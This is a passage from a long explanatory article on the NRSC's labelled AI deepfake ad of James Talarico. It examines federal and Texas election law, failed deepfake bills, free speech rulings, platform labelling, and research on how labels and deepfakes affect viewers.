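
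Accurate quotations would not settle that question in the NRSC's favour, because the NRSC invented the performance and the added remarks. Its best defence would be the "AI GENERATED" label, since a reasonable person who reads it will not think Talarico made the video. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would notice the label.

In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee, where it had been since it was introduced in March 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. A House version would let candidates sue to stop a deepfake and seek damages, with protections for news and satire. ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* listed that version as in committee with no vote scheduled. Neither bill appears to have advanced since, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January.

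Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported that Democrats hoped to require disclosure if they won control of Congress. They will have a Senate majority from January, but they would also need President Trump to sign the bill, or enough votes to override his veto. Reuters reported that his White House had released scores of AI-generated videos.

### The free speech objection

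Bans on political deepfakes face a serious constitutional problem because courts apply strict scrutiny to limits on political speech. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Cooksey argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would probably fail because the government could use a milder remedy. He also doubted that the FEC could draw a workable line between deception and parody. Courts have since overturned state deepfake laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

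The objection is weaker against labels. The Supreme Court decision that Cooksey cited treated disclosure as the milder remedy, and two of the expired bills would have required it. But CRS warned that compulsory disclaimers might also raise First Amendment concerns. A parodist could reasonably complain that a large label spoils the joke, but the NRSC would have a harder time making that complaint because it defended the ad as a way of showing voters Talarico's real words.

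In 2024, Cooksey described the dangers as mostly theoretical and quoted Public Citizen's concession that a careful viewer could still spot the flaws in a deepfake. Farid's assessment of the fake Talarico, which he gave Dale eighteen months later, makes these practical points harder to rely on.

Cooksey also argued that faked media was nothing new. He noted that in 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former Communist leader. People quickly recognised it as a fake, but Tydings lost his seat that year. The picture may not have caused his defeat, but it is an odd example if Cooksey meant to reassure people.

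### X, YouTube and Meta

That left private rules. Since May 2023, the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association, has condemned deceptive AI-generated content as a violation of its code of ethics. The code is voluntary and has no legal force.

Platforms have more power because they can label or remove a video. NPR reported that YouTube added a notice to the NRSC's Schumer ad, headed "Altered or synthetic content", which said that sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated". It is unknown whether the NRSC disclosed the use of AI or YouTube detected it. NPR mentioned no similar notice on X.

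YouTube's notice gave viewers a second chance to learn that the video was altered, but not which parts were fake. The same wording could describe a real interview with a computer-generated background.

Much less is known about how platforms treated the Talarico ad, including whether X, YouTube or Meta added a label.

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube also have disclosure rules for political ads, according to the Wiley alert. These rules may have little effect if the NRSC never paid to promote the video, since a platform could then treat it as an ordinary post.

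Reuters reported that Meta and X label some AI-generated content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. The change could matter for an ad like this because a fact-checker could explain that the tweets were real, the recording was fake and six of the remarks were invented, while a label shows only that AI was involved.

A user could write the same thing in a note, but X shows a note publicly only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful, which can take time on a partisan attack. Contributors should have found this note easier to agree on, since even the NRSC accepted that Talarico had not made the video.

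## Why did the Texas deepfake law not apply?

The NRSC released the ad too early for the Texas law to cover it. The law makes it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election, and the ad came out on 11 March, 76 days before the Republican runoff and 237 days before the general election. Some news outlets also reported that the law covers only state races, but its wording is unclear on that point. Even if the ad had come out in October, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the NRSC meant to deceive people with a video it had labelled, and the law might not have survived a free speech challenge.

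### What the law prohibits

Texas was the first state to regulate deepfakes in elections, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Did It First* (2024). In 2019 lawmakers added subsections (d) and (e) to section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. Subsection (d) contains the offence, a Class A misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail, and subsection (e) defines a "deep fake video".

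| What a prosecutor must prove | The NRSC's ad |
|---|---|
| The person created the video and caused its publication or distribution | Probably, though an outside firm may have made it |
| The person intended to injure a candidate or influence an election result | Yes |
| The video appears to show a real person doing something that "did not occur in reality" | Yes |
| The person made the video "with the intent to deceive" | Disputed |
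| Publication or distribution took place within 30 days of an election | No, on the usual reading |

The NRSC's main public defence, that the words were Talarico's own, would not have helped much under the Texas law. The law's definition of a deepfake depends on the action shown in the video, and Talarico never read those tweets out on camera, so a deepfake could still be illegal even if its script was completely accurate.

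The Texas law applies only to a person who both creates the video and causes its publication. If a contractor made the ad, the NRSC could have argued that it had only published the video. A court might have rejected that argument from a committee that had ordered the video, but the law's wording leaves room for it. A 2023 bill would have extended the law to anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake.

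### Does a label defeat intent to deceive?

The law has no exception for labelled videos, so the words "AI GENERATED" would only have been evidence of what the NRSC intended.

The label and the press release would have been fairly good evidence that the NRSC did not mean to deceive, as under the federal ban on posing as another candidate. But a prosecutor could have pointed out that the label was faint and that the NRSC could have shown voters the tweets without inventing remarks.

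The NRSC would probably have won. The prosecutor would have had to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and a badly designed label could result from carelessness or a wish to keep the picture uncluttered.

Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, published a YouTube video with a fake version of her opponent, Angelia Orr, and deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 19 February, 12 days before the primary, that a narrator says the ad is a parody made with AI only at the very end. Wall's spokesperson cited the disclosure as one of the campaign's safeguards. Angie Holan of the International Fact-Checking Network told the Tribune that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content" when they are scrolling quickly, although the Putin and Xi characters make this joke hard to miss. No prosecution over the video is known.

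### Counting the 30 days

The law's 30-day window opened on 26 April for the Republican runoff on 26 May, and on 4 October for the general election on 3 November. The NRSC released the ad more than six weeks before the first window opened.

Reporters and lawmakers have consistently treated the law's window as the 30 days before a vote. The law applies "within 30 days of an election", however, and the NRSC released the ad eight days after the 3 March primary. A very literal reading could extend the window to the 30 days after an election, because a rule on advertising rates in the same chapter specifies the days "preceding" an election. Nobody is known to have made this argument about the Talarico ad. It would be a strange reading of a law about influencing elections, since Talarico had already won the primary.

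It is also unclear whether the law covers a deepfake that a sponsor posts early and leaves online. A prosecutor could argue that a video still on the NRSC's account in October was being distributed in October. But the chapter's rule on "paid for by" notices expressly bans people from continuing to use an improper ad, and the deepfake subsection has no such wording. A sponsor who paid to promote the old video again in October would have a weaker defense.

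The short window makes sense because a deepfake released the weekend before an election leaves its target almost no time to respond, whereas Talarico had nearly eight months. But Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that "a lot of the damage" would already be done by the last 30 days. Campaigns also know exactly when they can release a deepfake without risk under the law.

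Texas has other election offences with no time limit, but they don't fit the ad well. They include misrepresenting one's identity in political advertising and agreeing to publish an ad that appears to come from someone other than its true source. The NRSC's logo was in the corner of the video, so the committee would have had much the same defence against these charges as against the federal ban on posing as another candidate.

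### Does the law cover only state races?

In June, Common Dreams (2026) reported that the law was limited to state races. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* and The Dallas Express reported the same, while PolitiFact mentioned only the 30-day limit. If the law does exclude federal races, a deepfake of a US Senate candidate would not break it, even within 30 days of the election.

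Title 15 of the Texas Election Code, which covers campaign money and advertising, "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government", according to Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*. Section 255.004 is part of Title 15, so this limit applies to it even though the section's own text does not distinguish between state and federal races.

Read literally, the provision would exempt Senate candidates such as Paxton and Cornyn, but not a super PAC or a party committee such as the NRSC. The Texas Ethics Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, uses similar wording in *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders*, which exempts federal candidates and officeholders from the laws the commission enforces but does not mention committees.

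Title 15 defines a candidate as someone seeking "public office", with no exception for federal office. The NRSC could still have argued that the Legislature meant to leave federal campaigns entirely to federal law, so Talarico was not a "candidate" whom a deepfake could injure under the title. But a prosecutor could have relied instead on the NRSC's intent to influence the result of an election. The NRSC's better argument might have been that federal campaign finance law overrides many state rules for federal elections.

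No court is known to have decided whether the law covers only state races. That reading may be right, but the news reports stated it with more certainty than the law's wording supports. PolitiFact's explanation, based on the ad's date, is safer because the date alone put the March ad outside the law.

### The ruling on fake text messages

Subsection (b), just above the deepfake ban, made it a crime to knowingly claim that a campaign message came from "a source other than its true source". Prosecutors used it against John Stafford, a Democratic activist who sent text messages that appeared to come from Republican or conservative campaigns. He was trying to expose the political leanings of candidates in nonpartisan local races, according to *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI* by FIRE, a free speech advocacy group.

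In September 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, ruled for Stafford in *Ex parte Stafford*. Applying strict scrutiny, the judges accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in preventing dishonest conduct that harms elections, but they found the law too broad. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) lists four parts of the law's wording that contributed to its breadth.

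| Wording the court criticised in subsection (b) | Does the deepfake ban share the problem? |
|---|---|
| Intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which describes most political speech | Yes, it uses the same words |
| "Represents", which could include true or neutral statements | No, the video must show something that did not happen |
| "Campaign communication", which could include messages only loosely related to a campaign | It does not use the term |
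| "True source", which the law did not define | No, it defines "deep fake video" |

The deepfake ban remains in force, as the ruling did not strike it down. *Stafford* concerned subsection (b), which predates the 2019 legislation. That legislation added only subsections (d) and (e), although the Texas Tribune reported in 2025 that courts had struck down part of it.

The National Law Review predicted in May 2024 that the deepfake ban would probably survive a challenge, mainly because it requires intent to deceive, which should protect parody and satire. A lower court had ruled for Stafford by then, but the Court of Criminal Appeals had not yet ruled. The argument still looks good after the final ruling. The judges were especially troubled that subsection (b) covered accurate, anonymous and satirical messages, but a prosecutor could not use subsection (d) against someone who was openly joking.

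FIRE, however, thought a similar proposal would very likely fail in court. HB 556, a bill for the 2025 session, also required intent to deceive and had a 30-day window, but it was broader than the existing ban because it covered text, pictures and audio made or modified with almost any software. FIRE's objection that political speech often tries to influence an election applies to both the bill and the ban.

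Judge Kevin Yeary, the only dissenter in *Stafford*, thought that falsely attributing a political message to someone else might be fraud that the First Amendment does not protect. He would also have read subsection (b) as banning only that fraud, so it would not cover pen names or parody. His reasoning fits a realistic deepfake better than it fit the text messages, because the video looks like proof that the person spoke. But a court would still have to decide whether a labelled video was fraudulent.

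The ban therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving, but the Talarico ad would have been a difficult test case for a prosecutor. The NRSC could have pointed to its label, the real tweets and the political subject, and the court might have preferred a clearer label to a jail sentence.

### How other states' laws have fared

Texas is one of 28 states with laws on political deepfakes. Texas and Minnesota each ban them for a set period before an election, while Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Maine's new law instead requires a disclosure.

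In *Kohls v. Bonta*, one of the free speech rulings against deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, the federal judge found that "counter speech is a less restrictive alternative to prohibiting videos". He accepted that fears about AI were justified but compared YouTube videos and posts on X to the newspaper ads and political cartoons of earlier times.

There was some counter speech about the Talarico ad. The Dallas Express reported that the NRSC's post on X carried a community note telling users that the video was a deepfake and "not Talarico speaking". According to the note's disclaimer, an "experimental AI contributor" had proposed it. Using AI to help correct an AI video is inexpensive and could be quick. But the part of the note that the newspaper quoted describes the speech as Talarico's "real past statements" and does not mention the invented remarks. It is also unclear how soon the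 note appeared, and people who saw a copy of the video elsewhere would not have seen it.

In *Stafford*, Texas argued that a reply to a deceptive message can come too late because "the damage is done once the message is relayed". The court agreed that this might sometimes be true. The argument was a weak justification for subsection (b), which covered true messages as well as false ones. It better justifies a ban on deceptive videos shortly before an election, but it would have been harder to use for an ad released in March.

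Oregon's law had its first test in 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a congressional primary, ran an ad that depicts Representative Janelle Bynum in a McDonald's uniform handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. The secretary of state's office opened an investigation in July after a complaint. The ad is much more outlandish than the NRSC's, so it raises the question of satire more directly and would be a less useful guide for Texas on realistic fakes with faint labels.

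### How the Texas reforms failed

In 2023 the Texas Senate passed SB 1044, which would have lengthened the law's pre-election window to 90 days. Even that bill might not have covered the NRSC's ad. The ad came out 76 days before the runoff, but Talarico was not on the runoff ballot, and the 90-day window for the general election would not have opened until early August.

In 2025 several lawmakers tried to remove the time limit altogether or require labels.

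| Bill in 2025 | Main change | Likely effect on the ad in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 401 (González) | Remove the 30-day limit | Illegal if the NRSC intended to deceive |
| HB 2795 (Talarico) | Remove the limit and add an offence for altered images | Illegal if the NRSC intended to deceive |
| SB 893 (Johnson) | Remove the limit, cover audio and images, and exempt obvious satire | Probably illegal if the NRSC intended to deceive |
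| HB 366 (Phelan) | Require disclosure of altered media in political ads | Legal with an adequate label |

The table assumes that the bills would have applied to a national committee's ad about a federal race. But all of them would have changed or added to the same part of the Election Code, so the NRSC could have raised the same objection about federal races as under the existing law.

Talarico wrote one of these bills a year before the NRSC made its deepfake of him. In *H.B. No. 2795*, he proposed banning deceptive deepfake videos at any time of year and covering people who had someone else make them. He also proposed a lesser offence for altered images, with a defence for anyone who put "a clear label" on the image and an exception for obvious satire.

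The bill's label defence and satire exception covered only images. Someone accused over a video would still have had to argue that they did not intend to deceive, as under the existing law. This seems backwards for satire, since campaigns make many satirical videos, but it meant that a label alone would not have protected the NRSC. The bill would have taken effect on 1 September 2025, six months before the ad.

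### Phelan's disclosure bill

Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the Texas House, got further with HB 366. During his 2024 primary, a political action committee sent voters a mailer with a fake picture of him hugging Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the US House. The designer had put Phelan's face on a picture of another Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries. Phelan told colleagues that his voters became so unsure of what was real that some did not believe Donald Trump had endorsed his opponent, even though Trump had.

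Phelan won by 366 votes, and critics noticed that the bill had the same number. Representative Tony Tinderholt asked whether the bill was a personal vendetta. Phelan replied, "It's simply a bill number," according to The Texas Tribune's *Once again, Texas Legislature unlikely to pass ethics legislation this year*.

Opponents also had more serious objections. Brent Money, a Republican, thought the bill would give the Texas Ethics Commission too much power to decide what was true. Others warned that the state could jail people over silly memes. The bill carried the same maximum jail term as the deepfake ban and had no exception for satire. But it would not have applied to most people posting jokes for free, because it covered only officeholders, candidates, political committees, people who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period, and people paid to publish such ads.

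The House passed the bill 102 to 40 in April 2025, The Texas Tribune reported. It then went to the Senate, where Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick assigns bills to committees. HB 366 was never assigned to one, according to the Dallas Observer. Patrick and Phelan had feuded for years, most bitterly over the House's impeachment of Ken Paxton. The feud may have been a reason, but Patrick did not explain what happened to the bill.

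SB 893, written by the Democratic senator Nathan Johnson, passed the Senate unanimously in March 2025 but died in the House, while a deepfake bill that the House had approved died in the Senate. An analyst from the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation testified that SB 893 balanced "electoral integrity" with free expression. Johnson said that people would still be free to make a candidate look like a flying monkey from *The Wizard of Oz*. The bill went to the House elections committee, chaired by the Republican Matt Shaheen, which never gave it a hearing.

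### Would the ad's label have met HB 366?

The NRSC's "AI GENERATED" label probably would not have satisfied Phelan's *H.B. No. 366*, which required a disclosure "indicating that the image, audio recording, or video recording did not occur in reality". The label describes how the NRSC made the video, and a viewer could think that it referred only to the flag or the background. A notice such as "James Talarico did not record this video" would have been much closer to the bill's wording.

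The Ethics Commission would also have set the label's font, size and colour, but the bill failed, so the commission never wrote those rules. It might have accepted "AI GENERATED" as the standard phrase, but it seems very unlikely that it would have accepted text as small and faint as the ad's.

The NRSC could have met HB 366's requirements in a few minutes by enlarging and rewording the ad's disclaimer. The bill would then have allowed the entire deepfake, including the invented remarks. That is a reasonable result for people who mainly object to viewers being fooled, but it would not satisfy those who think a campaign should never attribute invented remarks to an opponent.

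### Complaints in autumn 2026

The best-known attempt to use the Texas law in 2026 was in the race for lieutenant governor. On 19 September, the Democratic candidate, Vikki Goodwin, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office over two AI-generated videos of her that Patrick's campaign had released. Because lieutenant governor is a state office, the argument about federal candidates did not arise.

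The date was still a problem, because Goodwin filed on 19 September, 45 days before the election. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reported that she relied on the start of in-person early voting on 19 October, exactly 30 days after she filed. Her reading makes some practical sense, since a deepfake can influence people as soon as they can vote. But the law refers to "an election", not the start of voting, and courts are usually cautious about stretching a criminal law. The same argument would not have helped Talarico in March, because early voting for the runoff did not begin until May.

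Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, said the videos were "an obvious parody" and that the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election. The videos disappeared from Patrick's X account the day after the complaint. Goodwin's communications director said this seemed like "an admission of guilt", but the removal could equally have been a way to avoid trouble before the 30-day period began. Either way, the complaint may have achieved more than a prosecution could have before November.

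A Patrick video from earlier that month and an AI-generated ad from Paxton's campaign also used Talarico's likeness, according to the San Antonio Current. Both came out before the window opened.

There is no known charge against Patrick, and no known complaint or prosecution over an AI-generated ad shown between 4 October and election day. Some campaigns may still have broken the law, since police do not announce every complaint. Eight days before the election, *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) reported that experts thought the law was failing to keep pace with the technology. By then, campaigns had several possible defences, including parody, labels and the uncertainty about federal races, so a prosecutor may have seen little chance of a quick conviction.

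### Could Talarico have sued?

Section 255.004 creates a crime but does not itself give candidates a right to sue. Digital Watch reported that the failed 2025 reforms would have let candidates ask a court to block misleading ads. Without that option, Talarico would have had to rely mainly on general laws, such as defamation law. FIRE cites these laws as a reason Texas does not need broad new bans on AI-generated speech.

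A defamation claim would have been difficult to win. As a public figure, Talarico would have had to prove that the NRSC published a false and damaging claim of fact, and that it either knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The NRSC must have known that he had not made the video. But the tweets were his, and a remark like "Oh I remember this one" is hardly damaging.

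Under the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a made-up quotation can be libellous if it materially changes the meaning of what someone said. Talarico's best example would probably have been "So true, so true", which follows the line about radicalised white men. He could have argued that it made him sound delighted with wording he actually had reservations about. The NRSC would have answered that he still stood by the principles behind the posts, and that viewers could read the label. His victory in November would also make it harder to show that the ad had damaged him.

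Talarico could have sued over the unauthorised use of his likeness, but such claims suit product advertisements better than political speech, and the NRSC would have had a strong First Amendment defence. No lawsuit over the ad is known. Texas allows a year to sue for defamation, so he has until March 2027.

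## Do viewers notice the label, and do such ads change minds?

Many viewers miss a small label, and few people can reliably spot a good deepfake without one. A deepfake still influences people who know it is fake, though less than it influences people who think it is real. There is much less evidence on how deepfakes affect votes. No known experiment has tested the Talarico ad, so the findings below come from other videos, often about fictional people.

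### Noticing the label

The AAPC Foundation, which is affiliated with the political consultants' trade association, ran the closest test of political labels. It worked with consultants from both parties to make two versions of an ad in which a fictional mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. Both versions had the same script, but one used no AI and the other used it to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. The researchers showed each version to different people, with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment.

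Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers then paid more attention to the ad but also examined it more critically. The disclaimer made people more sceptical even of the ad made without AI. A disclaimer in large type measurably lowered trust, but many viewers never noticed one in small type. People who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

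The finding on small type is the most relevant to the NRSC's ad, whose label is small and mostly faint. But Campaigns & Elections doesn't report the sample size or the share of viewers who missed the small disclaimer, so we can't use the study to estimate how many people missed the NRSC's label.

The AAPC also has an interest in the result, because its members make political ads and have to add these disclaimers. The AAPC Foundation promotes the study as the first "practitioner-led" experiment of its kind in *Disclosed But Not Understood*, a conference session description. Julie Sweet, the association's director of advocacy, has used the study to warn legislators about disclaimer rules. In Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*, she and the host argue for policy based on data rather than "reactive regulation". Both main findings suit that argument, since they imply that large disclaimers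 hurt ads and small ones fail to inform anyone. The findings may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment.

"Penalty" is also an odd word for the loss of trust when AI did produce the candidate's face and voice, since a disclaimer is largely meant to make viewers more sceptical. The result for the ad made without AI is more worrying, although the disclaimer on that ad was false. That result would matter in practice if a state required the same disclaimer on ads that used AI only to clean up the sound.

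MediaScience, a company that tests advertising, got a different result when it tried four kinds of AI label on video ads. All four made viewers more aware of the AI without hurting the ads' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. People may mind AI less in an ordinary commercial than in a campaign ad.

The wording of a label matters too. In 2024, New York University researchers tested labels based on two state laws. Michigan's, which unlike the NRSC's did not mention AI, said that the video had been "manipulated by technical means". Most viewers who saw this label guessed that the makers had used something like video editing, as did most viewers who saw no label (Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024)).

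The label's position was less helpful. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that the placement of a disclosure also affects where viewers direct their attention. The NRSC put the tweets over Talarico's mouth and the label in a corner, where anyone reading along with the tweets had little reason to look.

### Spotting a fake without help

Viewers who miss the label have to judge for themselves whether the video is real. In June 2026, researchers at Utah Valley University published a test of a representative sample of 632 US citizens. Each person watched one of four videos, two real and two deepfakes, arguing for or against a fictional ballot measure.

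Almost 60% of people who saw a deepfake said it was real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). Only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as authentic, and the rest thought it was fake or were unsure. Participants who were most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong.

An older British experiment had a similarly poor result. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reported that 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake in a set of five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

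Viewers might do somewhat better with the Talarico ad, because the whispering and the scream don't sound like a candidate's own video.

In a poll taken during the campaign, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them (Rafferty, 2026, in *Scripps News poll*). This figure leaves out people who were fooled but never found out, and it may include some who were confused for only a few seconds.

Reuters supported its statement that deepfake ads "appear to be effective" with a 2025 study from the *Journal of Creative Communications*. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (Momeni, 2025) examined the comments under a deepfake of Hillary Clinton on Instagram and concluded that people struggle to identify such videos and that the videos affect their opinions. The comments can show that the video fooled some people. But the study is weak evidence that deepfake campaign ads work, because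 it was not an experiment, most viewers never comment, and a comment doesn't reveal what its writer thought of Clinton beforehand.

Telling people that a video is fake doesn't seem to help them see the flaws for themselves either, according to an earlier study, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. A label therefore works only if viewers trust it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the researchers put wrong labels on some faces, and viewers had no reliable way to reject those labels.

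### When viewers know it is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a warning cancels a deepfake's influence. The two University of Bristol psychologists ran three experiments. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

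Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, everyone rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes) and explained their rating. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

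| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Real video, no warning | Real video, falsely flagged as fake | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | Not tested | 53% | Not tested | Not tested | 12% |
| 2 (bribe) | 86% | 47% | 90% | 66% | 10% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 88% | 56% | 83% | 79% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the specific warning clearly reduced the deepfake's effect, by a little over 60%. The average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The percentage is rough because each of these groups had fewer than 50 people.

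People who didn't believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

One possible innocent explanation is that some participants treated the confession as part of the story, as they would in a film. Carter doesn't exist, so they had to judge a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the written answers but accept that they can't rule it out.

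A larger experiment with a different story had a similar result. For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in Britain to read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she saw a local politician driving the car. About half of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had seen no video did.

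Both teams used warnings much more prominent than the NRSC's label. Participants read them before the video started, and in the hit-and-run study the warning stayed on screen for at least five seconds. A faint label in the corner would presumably reduce a deepfake's influence less.

It is less clear how much of a video's influence should disappear once viewers know it is fake. Once people know that John Carter's confession is fake, they can learn nothing about him from it. Someone who knows that the Talarico video is fake can still learn from it that he wrote the tweets, and may reasonably think less of him for that, but should discount the invented remarks and the delighted manner. None of these experiments tested whether people can disregard the fake parts of a video and keep the true ones.

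Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues tested deepfakes of real politicians by showing over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a manipulated one. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who broke into the Capitol in 2021. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants.

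*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) found that people in both countries considered the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians. The damage was worst among the politicians' own supporters. A point-by-point fact-check after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.

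The researchers chose statements that were wildly out of character and used voice actors in 2021, so their fakes were easier to spot than the NRSC's. They were probably also more shocking, since hearing Pelosi praise rioters would upset her supporters more than hearing Talarico read his own tweets would upset his.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure say something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result", even if they recognise the ad as synthetic (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*). This is a plausible reason why such effects last. Forgetting the label is probably not the main problem. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, an earlier study with labelled videos of Joe Biden, participants remembered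 93.8% of the time that a statement came from a deepfake.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that people also went on believing written political messages labelled as AI-generated, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. That result is less troubling than the ones for faked confessions, because a written argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it.

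### Doubting real footage

If people learn to distrust video, politicians can dismiss real evidence against them as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that this worries him more than people being fooled by AI.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested something close to it by telling some participants that a real video was a deepfake. This lowered the share who found John Carter guilty because of the video from 90% to 66%. The difference in guilt ratings for the vegan influencer was small and could have been due to chance. Falsely calling a real video a deepfake may therefore sometimes help the person shown in it, but not reliably.

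Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a generic warning that said only that deepfakes exist. It did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less willing to believe what the person said, even when the video was real. They therefore advise against such warnings.

In a September 2026 survey by Catawba College and YouGov, 74% of Americans said they would worry that a realistic video of a candidate making a controversial statement could be fake. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) also reports that 72% expected people to become less confident that election content is real. Only half of viewers in the Utah study recognised a real video as real, which suggests that confidence has already fallen somewhat, though the same test has no earlier figure for comparison.

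The ad was a risk for the NRSC too, because a voter who learned that the video was fake might also dismiss the genuine clip of Talarico saying "God is non-binary".

### Do votes move?

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment in which 443 people encountered made-up political scandals as text, synthetic audio or homemade deepfake video. In some cases the deepfakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

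Deepfakes did plant false memories more often than text. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*, 6% of participants "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest for one of the two scandals and absent for the other. So the 20% is the top of a range that includes zero, and I would not expect a real campaign ad to come near it.

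An older study of 5,750 Americans also found that deepfakes of public officials fooled people no more than text headlines or audio did (Poliscidata's *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*). Deepfakes have improved since, and the higher figure for the paid service suggests quality matters.

In the Utah experiment, the real and fake videos changed people's opinions of the ballot measure by statistically indistinguishable amounts. This result is less alarming given that the measure was fictional, so nobody had a settled view of it, whereas most voters in a Senate race already favor a party. An argument for the measure is also no weaker when a synthetic person makes it.

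The Talarico ad's timing also makes it less likely that it changed many votes. The NRSC released it months before the general election, and in the study by Hameleers and colleagues, most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma had faded within a week. Repeated viewing could have prolonged the effect, since American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even worse of her. Talarico won in November, but that doesn't show whether the ad changed votes.

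### Does the sponsor pay a price?

In October 2026 the AAPC Foundation published a survey of 1,568 likely voters. Ninety-five percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% said it was unacceptable even if the video disclosed the use of AI (Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*).

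The question only partly fits the Talarico ad. It covers "So true, so true" and the other invented remarks, but not the tweets, which Talarico did write. Some of those voters might accept a deepfake that used only real quotations. But 84% also objected to a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice, presumably with the candidate's consent, so many people seem to dislike synthetic versions of politicians regardless of what they say.

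Consultants are more accepting of AI ads than voters are. In a separate AAPC survey, 68% of Republican consultants and 56% of Democratic ones thought it was ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the AI use is disclosed, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). That question did not mention opponents or invented words, so the gap between consultants and voters may be smaller than it looks.

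Disapproval of AI in campaigns doesn't necessarily change how people vote. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for things like ads and websites. But saying so in a survey is much easier than abandoning your party over an ad. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke concluded in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026) that parties have little electoral incentive to avoid deceptive AI, despite the public's worry about it.

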